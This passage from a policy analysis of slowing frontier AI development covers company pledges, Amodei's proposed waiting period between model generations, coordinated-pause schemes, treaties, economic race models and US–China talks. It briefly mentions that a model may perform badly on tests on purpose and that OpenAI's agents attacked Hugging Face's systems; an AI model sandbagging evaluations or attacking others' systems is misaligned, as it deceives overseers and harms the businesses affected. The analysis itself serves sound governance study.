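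These pauses partly served the companies' own interests. A developer itself benefits from protecting its models from theft, and one whose agents have just attacked another business needs to prevent a repeat. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the companies would accept more burdensome restraint for one another's sake.

Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, which recovered some of the lost time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, six weeks of improvements in methods would have the same effect as about 13 percent more computing power.

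The companies also kept releasing models, which broke no promise because none of them had promised to release fewer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, but it put the general release of further frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

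### A speed limit in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation because he did not expect voluntary steps to spread to every company. The law would require risk assessments before large training runs, internal use, and release. It would also require audits by government agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. Regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. States could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

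The most novel part is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule is a trial version. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would stop automated research from accelerating out of control.

The table shows why he wants a delay between models. It gives the number of new models per year if each model builds the next one and a company cannot start building until the wait is over.

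| Time needed to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The wait has little effect while a model takes half a year to build, but it would slow development considerably once AI can build one in days. A 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however quickly models can be built. The rule does not limit how much better each generation is, and companies can keep using older models to work on capabilities during the wait. Regulators would also have to decide how much improvement makes a model "much more capable", and a company could avoid the wait by releasing its gains in small steps.

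The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposals but doubts they are strong enough. He expects that a company could meet the law's requirements with a risk report that reveals little. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its actual policy.

OpenAI published a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes them as wanting shared standards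 to avoid putting "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

OpenAI's solution to the assurance problem is incomplete. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that passed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements in step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has at least promised to publish its own figures, which gives rivals some information without requiring theirs in return. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

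The table sets the main pledges against the questions that any mechanism has to answer.

| Pledge | Trigger | What it limits | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A careful rival nears AGI | OpenAI's competition with that rival | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Seoul commitments | Risk passes a company's own threshold | Developing or releasing that model | Each company | When safeguards reduce the risk |
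| Anthropic's June offer | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Anthropic's development, by an unstated amount | Systems that do not exist yet | Not stated |
| White House Accord | Signing | Nothing about pace | An auditor each company chooses | Not stated |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Using it to improve later models | Anthropic and its evaluators | After 14 days |
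| Amodei's proposed waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | Using it to improve later models | Government agency | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |

The five voluntary pledges have no stated penalty for a breach. Only the proposed law would let someone outside the company stop its work.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Anthropic had already addressed this objection in the offer, where Favaro and Clark identified the missing systems and promised to help build them. They also limited the condition to developers at or near the frontier, so a small company's refusal to stop would not release Anthropic from the pledge.

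The reply is only partly convincing. Until Anthropic names the developers and the evidence it would accept, it can always find one that has not done enough. The condition also covers companies in several countries, so a Chinese developer that received no offer of its own could prevent Anthropic's pause by continuing as before.

Amodei's second essay raises a further doubt about what Anthropic wants. He writes that pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, whereas Favaro and Clark thought it would be good to have the option. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every relevant developer paused. thezvi therefore asks him whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. If he would not, an offer of a joint pause gives Anthropic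 nothing it wants, and its June pledge is useful mainly as an offer to slow down.

### Announcements around a share sale

Critics also point to the timing. Anthropic made its June offer three days after filing confidentially for a public share offering, when investors had just valued it at 965 billion dollars. It listed its shares on 19 November, raising 81.3 billion dollars in the largest offering in history, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Tech Trenches adds that the company's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed the training delay as a risk to investors. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day the essay was published.

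The rise in the share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because investors had known about the delay for a month and a large index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in the prospectus would have carried legal risk. Outsiders still cannot confirm the original date, although an embedded evaluator with access to internal schedules could.

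A company could have published on those dates because it wanted good publicity or because it sincerely feared the technology. What it gives up is better evidence of its motives. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out a share offering by OpenAI in 2026 and cited the work needed on safety and cooperation. That is a real commercial sacrifice only if OpenAI had intended to sell shares this year.

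### Incumbents who write their own limits

Leading companies may propose safety rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs could not enter the market. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes the related complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down.

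These objections apply to some of Amodei's proposals more than others. Audits and risk reports have fixed costs, so they burden small developers most. If regulators compared each model with the industry's best, the waiting period would mainly affect the leading company, because a follower training a weaker model would not have to wait. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier and leave them subject to ordinary liability for harm. A new company with a strong model would still face rules drafted with advice from the leading companies.

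In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a stricter test of a leader's sincerity. He suggested that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while giving everyone else access. Howard argued that this would keep the frontier from advancing, although a rival might use the model to build a better one. He does not favour a slowdown, and was pointing out that Anthropic had done the opposite. The company's 14-day rule now applies his proposed restriction on research use for two weeks, but does not give rivals access.

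### Whether slowing gives up ground

The US administration has been sceptical of a slowdown from the start. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that White House officials accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks and using safety to slow its rivals. Officials and technology executives have also argued that any slowdown could give China a decisive advantage. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the race as unable to slow and the June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Zuckerberg objected more mildly in September, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security as a sign that companies could manage without a joint slowdown.

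Zuckerberg's argument works for dangers that a company can see in its own model and has reason to fix, but not for a danger that depends on every developer's pace. A company that waits alone bears the full burden of the delay, and its rivals may release a similar model anyway. Altman replies that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay by every American laboratory would therefore use up about 12 to 23 percent of that lead. He would protect the rest by keeping restrictions on exports of advanced chips. A year-long slowdown would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too, so the administration's objection has more force against a long pause than against the steps Anthropic has taken.

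## Designs for a coordinated AI slowdown

Researchers have drafted schemes that would bind several developers or governments at once, unlike the pledges in the previous section, none of which obliges a second company to slow down. The schemes differ mainly in what triggers the slowdown, what it limits, who must join and who can enforce it.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers stop together when tests reveal a danger. Their scheme has five steps:

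1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company whose model failed its own tests would stop alone and lose ground to rivals, which gives it a reason to test less rigorously or conceal the failure. If rivals also had to stop related work, the company would lose less by reporting the failure. But work on weaker models may not count as related, so a follower could catch up while the leader waits. Every rival would also learn from the report that the capability is within reach.

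The four versions of the scheme differ in who can make a developer stop. A voluntary pause relies on public pressure, so the public has to learn that a model has failed. A contract lets developers enforce the pause against one another, and a shared auditor also prevents any of them from hiding its result. Only a legal requirement binds a company that does not want to take part. The section on competition law compares the legal risks of the four versions.

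Frequent pauses would make any of these versions hard to sustain. Suppose five developers each train four models a year, and each model has a one-in-ten chance of failing its tests. The industry should then expect two failures a year. If each failure stops work for three months, the industry could spend half the year paused, and developers would soon press for easier tests.

### Treaties that could order a pause

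*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. Governments would set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Members would agree in advance that the institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

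The institutes do not have this power today. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models largely by arrangement with the companies. The treaty would also need a rule for when the institutes disagree. Suppose five institutes judge independently, each recognising a real danger 80 percent of the time and raising a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

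| Votes needed to order a pause | Chance of pausing when the danger is real | Chance of pausing when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

A simple majority does well here because the example assumes the judges are honest. A real institute answers to a government, and a government whose companies are ahead might tell its institute to vote against a pause. Such a government would probably demand a veto before signing.

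Researchers at MIRI propose a much stricter design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A lower limit would apply to further training of an existing model. Members would track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The restrictions could last for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely.

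The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would shrink the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that the AI industry would suffer. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon and lay out stages that could lead up to it. A ban on research goes well beyond what arms control treaties usually attempt. Inspectors would have to judge whether a mathematician's paper on faster training falls under the ban, which is harder than counting missiles.

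Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China. It would prohibit rapid acceleration by automated research, make frontier training centres publish their methods, and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a much simpler limit, a cap on the gigawatts of new data centres that each side may build.

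| Design | Trigger | What it limits | Members | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails a test | Related research and development | Frontier developers | The public, an auditor or the law, depending on the version |
| Conditional treaty | Audits above a compute threshold find unacceptable risk | Development of the model | States that sign | A network of safety institutes |
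| MIRI's draft | Entry into force | Training compute and research | A coalition led by the US and China | Member states |
| Kokotajlo's Plan A | A deal between the US and China | Acceleration by automated research | The US and China first | Verification by the parties |
| Cap on data centres | A deal between the US and China | New power capacity | The US and China | Each side watches the other |

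The cap on data centres is the easiest to check, because satellite images show large buildings and power lines. It is also the bluntest, since it restricts customer services along with research and does nothing about the chips already installed.

### What should set off a pause

Designers have to choose between triggers that measure danger and triggers that are easy to observe. A capability test measures danger most directly, but its result depends on how hard the tester tries. A developer can use weak prompts or allow too little time, and a model may perform badly on purpose. Tests that developers run only before release also come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

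Computing power is easier to measure, and a developer knows before training starts whether a run will exceed the threshold. Developers can stay under it by splitting one project into several runs or by improving an existing model, though MIRI's draft addresses the latter with a separate limit on further training. Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold, even if nobody cheats, because they reduce the computing power a given model needs. At the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, a threshold set today would in two years allow a model that would take eight times that much computing power to train now. At the same rate, a run at MIRI's limit could match GPT-4 after about 35 months of progress, and that much time has already passed since OpenAI trained GPT-4. The draft therefore also restricts research.

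If every developer promises to stop on 1 March, outsiders can tell when the promise comes due without measuring anything. But a fixed date doesn't depend on how dangerous the systems are, and it gives each developer a reason to rush its work beforehand, as the Soviet Union did before its offers to stop nuclear tests. A waiting period that starts from an event, such as the end of training, creates less of a rush, though the developer can still argue about when training ended.

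The conditional treaty combines two of these triggers, using computing power to choose which models to audit and the audit results to decide whether to pause. A model that stays under the compute threshold through more efficient methods is not audited and so cannot trigger a pause. Negotiators could partly address this by lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule. Halving it every eight months would match the earlier rate of algorithmic progress, but would steadily bring smaller companies and universities under the treaty.

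How a pause ends matters as much as how it starts. A fixed end date gives everyone an incentive to prepare for a sprint once it passes. If the pause instead ends when precautions are adequate, those who want to resume will argue that the precautions already are. The MIRI draft sets no end date, which protects against both problems but would commit governments to a period that may outlast the officials who negotiated it.

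### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI, followed by joint testing of models, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause.

A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes his hope that Trump and Xi might ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, and his description of a speed limit as "very difficult" because of military incentives. The post objects that nobody could detect a breach, because developers work behind closed networks and their work causes no explosion that others could notice. This objection applies to the weapons ban at least as much as to the speed limit, since a secret team could ask a model for help with a pathogen using few chips, while a race between model generations needs large data centres.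 The ban may therefore be among the hardest agreements to check, even though it is the easiest to sign. It still has some value, since neither government gains much from a weapon that could infect its own population.

Amodei draws on arms control for the speed limit. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei's essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The comparison suits a speed limit better than a pause, because the talks did not require either superpower to disarm. Their first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and left both sides able to destroy each other. Rivals that distrust one another can accept such a limit because none has to give up its deterrent. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, and both sides put several on each missile. A limit on how often a company may use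 a new model in research could likewise push developers to make larger improvements with each generation.

The launcher freeze also came when the two arsenals were roughly comparable, whereas China is behind in AI. If both countries slow by the same proportion, the United States stays ahead. Japan accepted a lower ratio of battleships in 1922 and left the agreement when it could build more. Amodei's plan makes a proportional slowdown harder for China to accept, because he wants to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The article also reports that he considers an agreement on a global pause unlikely. Perry World House's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), goes further and describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial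 general intelligence. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, though the same model can often serve both.

### How much time a speed limit buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the median delay that Amodei's proposals would cause in reaching an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and one that can do nearly all office work. The estimates use the model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

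| Measure | Delay to an AI that matches top AI researchers | Delay to an AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. The figures for the legal waiting period overstate its effect, since they assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

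Even the longest of these delays is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland expects it to take many years to reduce the risk to a very low level, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models that fail a safety review, because reviewers would have to judge risks that nobody can yet measure well.

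Lifland's opening move resembles Gorbachev's test moratorium, except that Lifland decides in advance what to do if the rival does not respond. Both moves work only if the rival prefers mutual restraint.

### Steps that need no partner

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, starts with a much less demanding step. A laboratory would first publish who can stop a training run or a running agent, along with the build and check times described in the section on verification. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop the run or agent, and a law would make the arrangement last.

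Each of a company's answers must name a person and a date, and include a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it has none. These details require a company to know its own procedures, which a statement like "we take safety seriously" does not. For example, it can't name the official who can halt a training run unless it has chosen one.

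A company gives up little by publishing how it governs itself, because doing so reveals nothing about its models and doesn't require anyone to slow down. Publication is a step towards restraint only if others can build on it. A rival that knows who can stop a training run at Anthropic knows whose decision to watch, but not what that person will decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues classified fifty older mechanisms, from referees to the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. That is encouraging, but people forget the small rules that led to nothing, so we can't use the list to estimate how often a first step leads to a second.

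Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest a similar test for governments in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They want steps that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown but would give officials the option to slow AI later. Research on verification fits that description, since it takes years and commits nobody to a pause.

### The first model of an AI race

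Economists and philosophers have also tried to work out what a slowdown would have to change. This work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care reduces speed, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

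A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number for how much it dislikes losing. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The highest level of care the leader can take is its lead divided by the enmity. If it took more, the follower would do better by cutting its own care and winning. With an enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. Raising the enmity to 1 lowers the limit to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

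The model helps explain why Amodei wants a large lead and why hostile language may be harmful. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind knows that cutting a few corners could win. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to punish cheating.

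### Why three laboratories race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories choosing how fast to advance from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, picks a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all of them. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

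Arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 percent to a laboratory. Only 0.25 points of this come from getting paid earlier, while the other 2.5 come from better odds of the prize. Slowing down gives that up and makes the world safer, but a laboratory that delays alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. (The danger here is the hazard added up over the whole period, not the final probability of catastrophe.)

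Under a common rule, all three firms delay together, so none loses any chance of winning and each counts the full reduction in risk. The industry then accepts another month of delay if it cuts risk by 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period, in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
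| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three laboratories; speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The common rule comes close to a pause. Progress continues because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is about three and a half times what a racing laboratory uses for research at the start. The 12-month delay in the table is closer to what politicians have discussed, but it still leaves an almost even chance of catastrophe.

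If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the gain from binding all three. But the restrained laboratory would profit from speeding up again, so Gan does not expect a voluntary pledge to last.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because its audits leave each laboratory free to choose how much research to do. The audits might still reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall to about 54 percent. But capability research would rise to 75 percent of computing power, leaving none for customers.

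More productive safety research speeds up the race because it reduces the benefit of waiting. If laboratories learn 25 percent more from a month of safety research, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. Because a delay would then remove less danger, each laboratory raises its research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk rises to 66 percent, reversing about a quarter of the gain. Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. If laboratories learn 25 percent less from a month, waiting achieves so little that they race at the maximum, and the risk reaches 89 percent.

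### What carries the result

Gan's model assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research. Gan then calculates how much arriving early must matter to make them do this. The model therefore cannot test whether rivalry causes the race. If the 50 percent figure and the other numbers are right, it shows that impatience and indifference to the others' danger are too weak to explain the race alone.

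The 75 percent risk at full speed and the 18-month period both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's results and Lifland's estimates do not independently support each other. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, the model can no longer explain why laboratories would race at the assumed speed and not faster.

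The share of the gap between racing and coordination that closes when Gan removes the link between speed and the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the link first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent when the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Policies that reduce the prize for being first are therefore not a substitute for making each laboratory bear the danger it creates.

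The model also leaves out factors a real pact would depend on. Each laboratory sets its research share once and cannot react when a rival pulls ahead, which rules out retaliation. Customers bring in no revenue during the period, there are no foreign rivals, and the danger ends when the period does. The difference between one laboratory's restraint and everyone's is probably the most reliable result, because assuming a smaller danger would change the size of that difference but not the reason for it.

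### The US–China dialogue

In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Three months later Trump received Xi in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

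An incident channel would not limit AI development, but it could stop a country from treating an accident as an act of war. A call could do this if one country's AI agents attacked the other's systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's. Each side would decide what counted as an incident, and would have good reasons to keep quiet about one that exposed a weakness. The 1963 hotline had the same limits. The test ban that followed it rested on years of negotiation, while Washington and Beijing have not begun to discuss a limit on AI development.

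The dialogue had not produced a slowdown by the start of December. In his 30 November essay, Amodei praised the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. A day later, Lifland still described a slowdown deal as something for Washington to attempt.

Before the summit, Trump rejected a slowdown. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The state-backed Chinese newspaper Global Times called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan a scheme to hold China back through technological barriers and shut it out of AI governance. Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

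Trump objects to slowing while the United States is ahead, whereas the editorial objects to a slowdown that comes with export controls and does not say whether China would accept equal limits without them. If Chinese leaders mainly want access to chips, Washington could trade some access for verified limits. If they mainly want to lead, that trade would only help them race. The editorial is weak evidence for either reading, because a newspaper can attack a rival's proposal without revealing the government's terms. Falcucci, in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, warns that calling China a "grave danger" makes it harder to win domestic support for cooperation. He cites a study of public opinion, whose findings may not apply to the leaders who would negotiate.

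### Followers and open models

A pact among the leaders lasts only until others catch up. If the leaders are nine months ahead (the middle of Amodei's range for the American lead over China) and the followers keep to the old pace, slowing to half speed would erase the lead in 18 months, and stopping would erase it in nine.

Followers may slow down too if they depend on the leaders. *America First*, a newsletter post, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down by itself. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying, they drop to three-quarters speed when the leaders drop to half speed, and they need 36 months to catch up instead of the 18 they would need at full speed. The leaders then have to choose between protecting their secrets and controlling the pace. If they prevented all copying, as Amodei wants,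 the followers would lose the most at first, but after that they would no longer slow down when the leaders did.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make membership harder to define. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them when a pause begins. Someone outside the pact can then improve the model with much less computing power than it took to train, perhaps little enough to stay below a treaty's threshold. A club of leaders would have to restrict publication before a model became dangerous, when members would find it hardest to agree that the restriction was necessary.

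Openness can also slow laboratories down. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Kokotajlo's plan to publish training methods relies partly on the same idea. Real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, which brings back part of the race. Published findings would also reach countries outside the agreement, so publication works best once the followers have joined.
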